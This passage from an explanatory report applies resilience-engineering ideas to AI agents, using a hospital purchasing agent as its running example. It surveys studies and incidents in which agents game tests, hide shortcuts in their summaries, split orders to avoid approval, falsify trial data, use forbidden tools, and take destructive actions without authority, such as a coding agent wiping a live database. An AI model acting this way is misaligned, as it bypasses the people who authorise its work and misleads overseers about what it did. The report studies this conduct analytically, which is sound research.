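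The steps agents take also vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different sequence, a pattern they call "what but not when". The sequence could matter on the ward. If the agent searches the catalogue before it writes to the ward manager, it may find a cheaper product that brings the order below £500, so that it no longer needs her approval.

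### Dividing the variance

The analyst can find out how much of the agent's variation follows from its circumstances by changing one circumstance and repeating the task many times. She would use a test copy of the ward's systems, where orders have no real effect. Suppose the ward needs goods worth £640, above the £500 limit for orders without approval. The ward manager is there to answer the agent's request in 100 runs, and in another 100 the agent gets an automatic reply that the manager is away until Thursday.

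In 10 of the 100 runs with the manager present, the agent splits the order into two smaller ones that need no approval. With the manager away, it does so in 50 of 100. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Let *Y* be 1 if the agent splits the order and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be the condition, with the manager either present or away. The law of total variance divides the variation in *Y* into two parts:

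Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*C*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*C*])

The first part is the average variance within each condition. The second is the variance between the averages of the conditions. An event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives:

| | Manager present | Manager away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a split order | 0.10 | 0.50 | Overall average 0.30 |
| Variance within the condition | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | Average 0.17 |
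| Squared distance from the overall average | (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.04 | (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04 | Average 0.04 |
| Total variance | | | 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21 |

About four-fifths of the variance is within conditions, and nothing the analyst recorded explains it. But the agent splits orders five times as often when the manager is away, and with 100 runs per condition, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Most of the variation is therefore chance, but the agent also changes its behaviour systematically when the manager is absent. An analyst who looked at single runs would find the agent erratic and might never notice this effect.

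A small test could miss it too, because with ten runs under each condition, a difference of one split order against five could easily be luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show how misleading a few runs can be. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Identical runs of a typical combination varied more than the averages of the six combinations did. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28 and 44 per cent of the time.

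How the variance divides also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the manager is away on only one day in ten, the variance between conditions falls to about 0.014 out of a total of 0.120, although the agent behaves as before in each condition. The two rates, 10 and 50 in 100, are therefore more useful than the share of variance that the conditions explain.

Researchers also divide variance this way to judge how far they can trust a single score. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 29 tasks about predicting scientific results five times, with the task as the condition. Differences between tasks accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance in single scores, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the rest, though the estimate is uncertain with so few tasks. On one task, ranking 19 versions of an underwater adhesive, the five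 scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.975.

What counts as chance in such a calculation also depends on which conditions the analyst has recorded. Suppose she uses the ward's real order history instead of a test, and half of the orders placed in the manager's absence were for goods about to run out. If the agent split all of those orders and none of the others, it would still have split 50 per cent overall. This variation would count as chance until she added urgency to the conditions, which would then explain all of it. She should therefore look for missing conditions before attributing variation to sampling.

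### Why a shift does not prove a purpose

The agent may respond to the manager's absence or only to the wording of the automatic reply. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions five times without changing their meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", for example, mean the same thing. Many of the models succeeded less often after the rewording, although most of them coped well with tools that failed or returned errors. So the phrase "for urgent matters" in the automatic reply could make the agent hurry whether or not anyone is available to approve the order. The shift from 10 to 50 would be just as systematic, but the manager's absence would not have caused it.

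The analyst can test whether the agent is responding to the wording of the automatic reply or to the lack of approval. She keeps the automatic reply but adds that a deputy will approve orders within the hour. If the agent now splits only about 10 orders in 100, the phrase about urgency was not enough to cause the shift. She then brings the manager back but makes the approval system return an error. If the number of split orders rises again without an automatic reply, the agent is probably responding to the lack of approval. If so, it should also stop splitting orders when the error goes away. Each test needs fresh runs, because a record of earlier split orders could lead the agent to keep splitting them.

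The change must also serve the goal. The agent's instructions are to keep the ward supplied at a reasonable cost, and a split order does this if the goods would otherwise run out before Thursday. If the shelves hold enough for two weeks, splitting brings no benefit and may add a second delivery charge. An agent that splits orders just as often in that case is probably following a routine that happens to help when stock is low. A split order can be purposive, meaning that it serves the goal, and still break the hospital's rules.

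Showing that a behaviour serves a goal is not enough to show that it is an adjustment. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, including the seven with the highest scores. Breaking the rules served the goal of a better score, but only a few runs did it, under fixed conditions, so the study gives no sign that circumstances prompted it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report what the delivered programs did and "make no claim about intent". An analyst on the ward should describe split orders in the same way.

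The evidence for adjustment would be stronger if the agent changed its method when the old one stopped working. Suppose the supplier begins to merge all orders from the same day, so two small orders become one large order that needs approval. An agent with a fixed habit of splitting orders would keep splitting them, to no effect. An agent that adjusts might look for a cheaper equivalent, or ask the manager's office who else can approve the purchase. This test is hard to interpret because the model's training text probably contains many examples of people getting round a missing approval, and a method that is new to the ward may be among them. Still, if the agent switches to a method that works and gives it up once the manager returns, the analyst has good reason to expect similar behaviour when the next obstacle appears.

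### Does the word "purposive" claim too much?

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that describing agents as merely random is misleading. According to the essay, agents act on what they observe in pursuit of a goal, so their steps vary because their surroundings vary. The essay calls this "counter-nondeterministic". For example, if someone asks an agent for the exact date of her graduation, it might search old emails, a calendar or photographs. Nobody can predict where it will find the date, but there is only one right answer, and an agent with enough access should eventually find it.

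The essay describes agents getting past obstacles by correcting a request that a changed system has rejected, searching for a file that has moved, or using an error message that happens to contain the information they needed. These are all purposive adjustments as defined here, because the obstacle prompts the change and the change serves the task.

However, GitHub Next offers examples but no measurements, and the argument leaves out variation unrelated to the surroundings. The 1,000 requests about Feynman differed only in how the server grouped them, so the 80 different texts were not a response to anything in the task. Adjustment also doesn't require randomness. Once the engineers had removed the numerical differences, the model gave the same answer every time it received the same request, but it could still answer a different request differently. Similarly, the ward's agent could behave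 identically in identical circumstances and still change its order when the catalogue changes. The claim that agents can be relied on to reach their goal is also too strong for agents that succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Randomness can sometimes help, though. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of its tasks at temperature one but only 20.4 per cent at temperature zero, while another did about equally well at both of its temperature settings. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that tries different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that always follows the same plan. Chance can give an agent alternatives, but an alternative becomes an adjustment only if the agent chooses or keeps it because it suits the conditions.

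The opposite objection is that people who speak of "purpose" read too much into a trained pattern. Hägele and colleagues describe a language model before reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) as a system that moves from one state to the next without optimising anything. Developers have to train it to pursue a goal, and very few possible systems of this kind would consistently pursue a fixed one. Hägele and colleagues also found that variance makes up more of the error in longer runs, which fits this view. If the objection is right, an observer who sees an agent split an order may be imagining a plan when the agent is only producing a likely continuation of the text.

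This is a good reason not to assume that an agent has one stable goal behind everything it does, but FRAM doesn't require people to have such a goal either. *A FRAM Glossary* lists habit, experience, demands and available resources among the things that determine what a person does. A clerk who learned years ago to split large orders when the manager is away may no longer think about why. His habit is still an adjustment if it depends on the manager's absence and keeps the ward supplied. An agent's behaviour can also be an adjustment even if it comes from training. Hägele and colleagues themselves compare agents with people, who also often act in ways that serve no consistent goal.

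To call an agent's adjustment "purposive" in a FRAM analysis, the analyst must be able to predict which conditions change the agent's Output, in which direction, and what the agent is likely to do when it meets a similar obstacle in another form. She does not need to know whether the agent is conscious, understands why the hospital has an approval limit, or deserves blame. The adjustment need not be the best one available, since people's approximate adjustments seldom are.

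If the agent splits orders because nobody can approve them, the hospital can appoint a deputy and expect most of the extra split orders to stop. If a phrase in the automatic reply is the cause, a deputy would make no difference, and the hospital would have to reword the reply instead. Neither measure would affect the 10 orders in 100 that the agent splits even when the manager is at her desk. To stop those, the hospital would need a check on every order, such as one that adds up the day's purchases before any reaches the supplier.

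## What do agents do when a task is blocked or a rule is in the way?

In the invented figures for the ward, the agent split half of its large orders when nobody was there to approve them. Researchers have put real agents in similar positions by blocking the permitted way to do a task or by demanding results that no permitted method can achieve. Some agents broke a rule in most runs and others never did, so the details of each experiment matter.

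### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

Programmers check software with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on an example and compare its result with the expected one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter such tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In one version, the model changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, it kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the code had to give two different answers to the same input. An agent that followed the description would fail in both versions, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests and told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

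Eight models from 2025 attempted 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software, both with one expected test answer altered and with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repairs with an altered answer and 54 per cent with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles with an altered answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. In one repair, an error code had to equal two different strings at once, so GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string.

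Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several attempts, with a report on each failure, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory repairs from 33 to 38 per cent. The standard set-up sent agents back to work after each failed attempt. When agents could instead end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and that of OpenAI's older o3 from 49 to 12, so most of the OpenAI models' cheating depended on having no accepted way to stop. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

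Newer models differ even more from one another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on 20 impossible coding tasks at three levels of pressure, with 120 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs, always by rewriting its solution to satisfy the task's faulty test and never by editing the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of their combined 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238.

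### Does pressure change what agents do?

A model that cheats on an impossible task might cheat just as often without pressure, so Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of pressure separately in *PropensityBench*. They gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden tool that could do the same job. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that it was not at fault. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. If the agent did not use the forbidden tool, it received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 per cent by the end of the messages.

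These figures do not show how much of the rise the pressure caused, because an agent had one round without pressure but up to 13 rounds in the full test. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of using the forbidden tool in every round. The probability that it uses the tool at least once in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³

| Model | Used the tool in one round without pressure | Expected over 13 rounds at the same rate | Observed in the full test |
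|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 38.7% | 77.8% |

The expected figures are upper limits because a model is more likely to use the tool in some scenarios than in others, which lowers the total. Repetition alone could still account for the whole rise in the first three models, but not for the rise in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either the messages or the growing record of failed calls must have made that model more likely to use the forbidden tool.

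*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models, several of them from 2026, on 40 tasks in which performance targets conflict with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one task, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, and the other 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. An agent built on Minimax-M2.7 called those 25 values likely data entry errors, although nothing suggested this, and overwrote them all.

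A panel of language models judged how often each agent had deliberately broken a rule. The rates ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 per cent. Each task had one wording that ordered the agent to reach a target and another that only described what reaching it would bring. Among the 473 pairs of runs that finished under both wordings, agents broke a rule 159 times when ordered and 139 times when not, so a direct order made little difference. Both wordings contained a target, so the experiment cannot show how often the agents would falsify records without one.

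*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) includes a matched control, which this design lacks. Agents set wages in a simulated economy while their cost target tightened every ten periods. By the last phase, the target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models then paid the illegal wage and three kept to the minimum. In the control, the target never fell below the minimum, and every model obeyed the law throughout. In a second task in the same simulation, models also broke the law only after they could no longer meet the target legally. The violations were therefore purposeful but illegal adjustments.

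In *EAIR* (2026), agents broke a spending limit much as the ward's agent does when it splits an order. Several agents shared a budget of $40 a quarter for compensating customers, and each could approve up to $20 by itself. Under mild pressure to meet service targets, they overspent the budget through individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 runs, and under strong pressure in 26 of 30. The difference of five runs could easily be chance. The high rate under mild pressure is more informative, because it shows that agents can break a shared limit without much pressure, even when each keeps to its own limit. The extra payments under strong pressure did not improve service, as the agents met the service target 7.3 per cent of the time at both levels of pressure.

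Agents also take shortcuts when nothing stops them from doing the task honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents, which took them in 20.8 per cent (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of runs. The rate was only 16.3 per cent on a task whose data contained no real pattern, where honest work could achieve the least, and 82.5 per cent on a task where the training and test data overlapped. How easily an agent can find and use a shortcut may therefore matter as much as whether it needs one.

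### One set of runs, three scores

Shortcuts also make it hard to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

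| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of METR's three values for the model puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three values robust, and adds that the wording of the tasks and of the evaluation's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

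These values are relevant to FRAM's principle that work succeeds and fails in much the same way. An agent solves a hard task by reading error messages, searching files and trying another approach when the first one fails. It finds hidden answers the same way. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models attempted twenty coding tasks, and on one task all eight searched in a way that usually counts as a sign of cheating. That task was to repair a failed build, which requires looking at the system's build configuration, so the paper treats these searches as ordinary engineering.

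The principle does not fully cover METR's result, though. Hollnagel's argument for it concerns judgements made in hindsight, but METR did not need hindsight to call the extraction of hidden source code cheating, because the task's rules already prohibited it. An analyst needs to know both how a run turned out and, separately, whether the agent broke a rule.

A score based only on results can miss a broken rule. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer service agents that had to get a customer's confirmation before changing a record. The agents kept this rule when they were not under pressure. Under pressure, an agent built on Anthropic's Haiku model broke it in 29 of 128 runs, and one built on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. In the first round of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 violations still earned full marks because the database ended in the expected state. A FRAM analyst who recorded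 only the timing and precision of the Output would also miss these violations, because the customer's confirmation is a Precondition.

### A deleted database and a reset mailbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked after a query returned no data. It also told him that nobody could restore the database, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate live databases from those used in development.

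The agent had met an unexpected empty result, and the permitted response was to report it and wait. It was able to change the live database because its tools had access and only an instruction prohibited changes. The agent's talk of panic is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked for a reason will write a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened earlier in the run. A single run also cannot show that the empty result prompted the command.

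Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, documented a similar case in more detail. They gave agents email, chat and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher sent an agent called Ash a fictional password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email. She was not Ash's owner, the person with authority over it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept asking, it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash checked with her again.

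The reset erased the email set-up on Ash's machine, so the agent could no longer use its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the mail system by hand. The message with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, but Ash reported that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change her password. The agent sought approval before taking a drastic step, but from someone who had no right to give it, and it had misunderstood where the email was stored. Both mistakes would have been hard to spot in its request for confirmation.

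*The Troy Moment* (2026) recounts the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents also searched for other routes there after the ordinary ones had failed.

### Useful improvisation, empty results and overstepping

We can sort these cases by whether the action achieved the task's purpose and whether the agent had the authority to take it.

| | Within the agent's authority | Beyond the agent's authority |
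|---|---|---|
| Achieves the aim | An agent installs a missing program and finishes the job | The ward's agent splits an order to avoid the approval limit, and the goods arrive in time |
| Misses the aim | Code gives the required answers only for the examples in the tests | An agent rewrites patients' laboratory values to fill a trial |

*Useful improvisation* achieves the aim by permitted means. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested installed missing software or wrote small programs to get past an obstacle. One spent hours setting up an email service, comparing providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions. But the agents usually got stuck or asked for detailed instructions, even when they had permission to act alone. A nurse who borrows infusion sets from the next ward is improvising in a similar way, but the nurse can see that ward's shelves and ask whether anyone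 there needs the sets, while an agent knows only what its tools return. Ash's reset began as this kind of improvisation and did damage because the agent could not see what it was erasing.

*Shortcuts that meet the measure but miss the aim* resemble the Danish spine clinic's habit of assessing referrals without looking at the scans. The physicians there were at least relying on earlier checks by other doctors, but when code recognises its own test, nobody will supply the missing function later. In a less clear case, Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied a faulty test by making software prefer outdated settings and justified this as compatibility with older versions. A second model that was checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

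*Actions beyond what anyone authorised* include the database deletion, Ash's reset and the use of a forbidden tool. A clerk who approved a £640 order with the ward manager's password would be doing the same, even if the order was exactly what the ward needed, because the category doesn't depend on the result. A failed attempt can count too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when blocked coding agents should ask for help, treats a request to guess a password or open a protected file as a failure whether or not the request succeeds.

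All of these would count as workarounds under the nursing researchers' definition. Because that definition covers both the borrowed infusion sets and the falsified trial records, an analyst still has to ask what each workaround was for and whether whoever did it had the authority. Both questions matter for the ward's split order, which serves patients well but removes the manager's control over spending.

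People's workarounds are often invisible to those around them, as with the physicians who each invented extra grades of urgency. An agent leaves a record of every step, but its summary may omit the shortcut. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that purchasing agents openly justified their violations, and contrasts them with GPT-4, which made an illegal insider trade in an earlier experiment and hid its reasoning from its manager. In the 2026 coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the faulty test in only 19 of the 103 runs in which it cheated, so an analyst who relied on its reports would have missed most of those shortcuts.

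### Misread instructions, lack of skill or trained habit?

Unclear instructions explain part of this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues tested four wordings of the instructions on the puzzles with contradictory tests. In the loosest, they told the agent to follow the description and pass all tests, which was impossible, and left it to choose between them. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain any faulty test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under the loosest wording to 1 per cent under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 per cent to 33. However, GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of the contradictory software repair tasks under much the same strict instructions. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt stressing valid results lowered the rate of shortcuts by only 6.2 percentage points on average.

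Agents can usually identify the rule when someone asks about it. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested agreed in over 99 per cent of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge 17 of its own rule-breaking runs, and it called 14 of them unethical. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated on 86 per cent of the coding runs.

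This rules out simple ignorance of the rule, but a model can answer a direct question correctly and still not apply the rule in the middle of a long task. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, used the forbidden tool in 15.8 per cent of scenarios when the tool's name suggested harm and in 59.3 per cent when the name sounded harmless, although the instructions contained the same explicit warning in both cases.

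Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the experiments. The agents that paid an illegal wage were able to comply, since they had obeyed the law as long as a lawful wage could meet the target. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that are easy in their original form. Even a highly skilled model could not pass those versions honestly, and a better programmer may find a shortcut sooner. METR's tasks, by contrast, have honest solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on some that it could not solve and on others that it could, but we cannot determine the proportion from the three time horizons.

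Skill matters more for the damage an agent does once it has left the permitted route. Ash would have had no reason to do the reset if it had known that the message would stay on the provider's server. An agent that understood email better might have looked for a narrower way to delete one message, but it could still have taken instructions from the wrong person.

Training may also reward shortcuts directly. Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding code that passes tests, and code that merely recognises the test earns the same reward unless somebody catches it. *Truthgate* (2026) cites evidence that tricks learned in production coding environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues suspect something similar, because most models cheated more when they had a full set of software tools, as they probably did in training. A trained habit would also explain why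 agents in *BAITBENCH* took shortcuts they did not need. The support is indirect, though, because these experiments compared finished models and did not vary their training.

A model's tendency to cheat can still depend on how badly the task is going. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern of internal activity that tracks this in three openly available models. The researchers derived the pattern from everyday stories that contained no cheating. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, made that model cheat less, but weakening it further made the model begin to read failed tests as passed. In at least this model, then, the pattern helps to cause cheating.

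The pattern worked differently in GPT-OSS-20B, where it distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures. Something like a sense of failure was therefore not enough to make this model cheat.

The role described in an agent's instructions can also affect whether it breaks rules. Li and colleagues compared two tasks in which agents checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report, with nearly identical tools and possible actions. The models broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, and in 4.5 per cent when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Li and colleagues suggest that the two settings may imply different risks and degrees of accountability. If they are right, the ward's agent might treat the £500 limit differently depending on whether its instructions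 describe it as a purchasing assistant or as the person responsible for keeping the shelves full.

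## Do agents add to a system's capacity to adapt?

*Adaptive capacity* is a system's potential to change how it works when demands go beyond what it is ready for. An agent that splits an order because nobody can approve it has changed its method, but that alone does not give the ward adaptive capacity. Woods (2019), in slides on complexity, adds that adaptive capacity exists before the disruption that requires it. A ward with a spare crate and a second supplier has it even in a month when it needs neither, while a ward that finds a substitute on the day may have been lucky.

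Hollnagel and Woods have each proposed criteria for a system's capacity to adapt. Hollnagel lists four things an organisation must be able to do, and Woods describes what happens when people or organisations come close to their limits.

### Hollnagel's four potentials

*RAG*, a chapter on measuring resilience, defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep up its required operations in expected and unexpected conditions. Counting accidents can't measure resilience in this sense, because it is something a system does. The chapter instead examines four abilities, which Hollnagel later called potentials.

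Hollnagel (2010) describes responding as dealing flexibly and effectively with regular and irregular conditions, and learning as understanding correctly what happened in the past and why. Monitoring means following short-term developments and threats, while anticipating means looking for long-term threats and opportunities. Hollnagel (2020) specifies that an organisation should monitor itself as well as its surroundings, and anticipate the effects of its own actions.

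According to the 2010 slides, a system that lacks any of the four abilities is not resilient, however good it is at the others. An agent that found excellent substitutes but never learned which ones the nurses had thrown away would not meet this strict standard. Nor would a nurse on her own who copes well with every shortage but has no time to find out why shortages happen. But Hollnagel writes mainly about organisations, and *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience* applies the four potentials to a whole hospital ward. It is therefore fairer to ask whether adding an agent improves the ward in any of the four without weakening it in another.

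Even an organisation with all four may fail to use them when it needs them, as a later chapter also called *RAG* acknowledges.

### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

Woods's 2018 theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021, *Graceful extensibility in asset management*). From these two assumptions, Woods derives ten statements about *units of adaptive behaviour*, which can be anything from a single process or person to a team, an organisation or a network.

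Each unit can handle only a limited range of events. Its *capacity for manoeuvre* is the unused part of that range, and the unit reaches *saturation* when current demands use up all of it. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses near its limit. A system with *graceful extensibility* keeps working by finding new resources, responses, relationships and priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident.

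No unit has enough range to manage every surprise alone. Neighbouring units can extend its capacity, for instance by lending it supplies, or constrict it by adding to its demands. Woods describes three ways adaptation breaks down. In *decompensation*, problems grow faster than a unit can respond. When groups *work at cross-purposes*, each pursues its own goals in a way that makes the others' work harder. A unit can also get *stuck in outdated approaches* after the world has changed. His 2019 slides illustrate the first two with urban firefighting. A crew that waits until it is certain it needs help asks too late, so commanders try not to send every crew in at once. Crews can also endanger one another by using opposing hoses or blocking an escape route.

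Moerman and colleagues tested Woods's theory on the Fyra, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. Services began in December 2012, and the operators withdrew every train the next month after continual faults, with no fallback ready. The case matched 21 of the theory's 24 detailed patterns, but a single researcher classified the evidence, and the theory's broad statements are easy to match to a project that failed so thoroughly. The central concept, capacity for manoeuvre, was one of the three that did not match, and Moerman and colleagues suggest that there is still no way to measure it. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing what to ask about an agent than for predicting what it will do.

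### Could a machine be one of Woods's units?

Woods's wording seems to allow for agents adding to a system's capacity to adapt. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) quotes his requirement that a theory should explain how "a unit at any scale" can adjust how it adapts. His examples in 2019 included cells, healthy hearts and bone that remodels itself. None of these has a mind, so a unit cannot need a mind to qualify.

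An autopilot comes closer to the ward's agent. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, gave its capacity for manoeuvre a formula. For actuator *i*, a device that moves one of the aircraft's control surfaces, the share of its range still free at time *t* is

*c*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − |*u*ᵢ(*t*)| / *u*ₘₐₓ,ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is how much movement actuator *i* is using and *u*ₘₐₓ,ᵢ is the most it can deliver. If a surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is already using 15, a quarter of the range remains. The aircraft's reserve at each moment is the smallest fraction left on any actuator, because the aircraft may lose control if even one actuator reaches its limit.

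Existing autopilots switch themselves off when they can no longer cope, which may hand the aircraft to the pilot at the worst moment. Eraslan and colleagues tested arrangements in which the pilot monitors the reserve. In one, the pilot takes over when the reserve runs low. In another, the autopilot keeps flying, and the pilot gives it an estimate of how much control the aircraft has lost to damage and a setting for how far it may relax its targets to preserve some reserve. In simulated flights by an airline pilot and several students, these arrangements kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left larger reserves.

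A machine can have capacity for manoeuvre, and a person can extend it. The formula works because engineers know the limit of every actuator. The ward's agent has known limits on its steps and cost, but nobody knows how unusual a situation can become before the agent starts to make bad decisions.

According to Moerman and colleagues, a unit is responsible for its goals in the sense that it experiences the consequences of meeting or missing them. This part of the theory is harder for a machine to satisfy. If "experiences" refers to conscious experience, it would also exclude Woods's cells. On a broader reading, the consequences must affect what the unit does or whether it survives, as they do for a cell that fails to find food. The agent meets this broader condition only in part. A rejected order changes its next step, but if the ward runs out on Wednesday afternoon, the nurses and patients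 bear the consequences. Thursday's run starts as usual unless the agent's instructions or data include a record of what happened.

By this test, the agent is a unit of adaptive behaviour for at most the length of a run. The whole ward, including its nurses, its manager and the agent, qualifies much more easily.

### How do current agents meet the criteria?

Agents are best at recovering from unexpected failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the models they tested coped well with tools that failed or returned errors. GitHub Next compares this ability with established ways of making software robust, such as retrying failed requests or using a "circuit breaker", which stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. A programmer must set these up beforehand, whereas an agent can read an error message and try something nobody had planned.

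An agent's ability to adapt depends partly on its surroundings. GitHub Next advises programmers to explain rejected requests in detail and to report what succeeded even when the operation as a whole failed. Adapting is harder without this information, and harder still when a failure produces no error at all, such as when a delivery never leaves the warehouse.

Agents must also recognise when they are near a limit. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) describes anticipation as seeing signs of trouble early enough to begin adapting. The impossible coding tasks test agents later, after every permitted method has failed. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol usually cheated, while two recent Claude models almost always reported the faulty test. Reporting an impossible task shows that an agent can recognise a contradiction in front of it, but not that it would have noticed trouble building up.

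A hospital could test this with a copy of the ward's systems in which deliveries arrive a little later each day. It would record how many infusion sets were left when the agent first warned the manager. Warnings at 60 sets and at five would both count as asking for help, but if the ward uses 20 sets a day, five sets would last only six hours.

People also misjudge their limits, so the agent's mistakes do not disqualify it. In Woods's theory, units normally overestimate what they can handle and underestimate the demands on them, and they correct these errors by comparing their own view with others'. Ash, the agent that reset its mailbox, needed someone with access to the mail server to tell it that the secret was still there.

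Whether agents ask for help depends on the options people give them. GPT-5, for example, cheated far less once it could flag an impossible task for a person. A hospital that gives its agents this option therefore adds to its adaptive capacity without changing the model, as long as somebody answers. The agent must also choose the right person, which an agent called Ash failed to do.

Keeping lessons between tasks is more difficult, because using a language model does not normally change the model. The agent loses what it worked out in one task unless the software saves it and includes it in a later run. With a file of notes, the agent could record that a cheaper infusion set does not fit the ward's pumps and avoid ordering it again. Such notes are useful, but Hollnagel's potential to learn requires a correct understanding of what happened and why. After ten late orders that caused no trouble,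 the agent might note that waiting until four is safe. But the ward may have had plenty of stock on all ten days, in which case the note would mislead the agent in every later run.

Woods describes how the operators of critical digital services learn from disruptions. After an outage, the people involved review it at length, without looking for someone to blame, to develop skills for the next one, which they expect to be different. An agent's complete record of its steps would help in such a review, but somebody would have to add whether the people affected, such as nurses, had managed.

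Agents coordinated poorly in at least one relevant test. The agents in *EAIR* that overspent their shared budget were working at cross-purposes in Woods's sense, since each served its own customers in ways that harmed the other agents. However, the test did not interrupt a plan that the agents had already agreed on. In *Risks Out-of-Control*, the slides for a December lecture, Woods (2025) calls for tests in which an event disrupts organised work and the agents have to adapt together, then resume the work despite lingering effects.

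### A week without the main supplier

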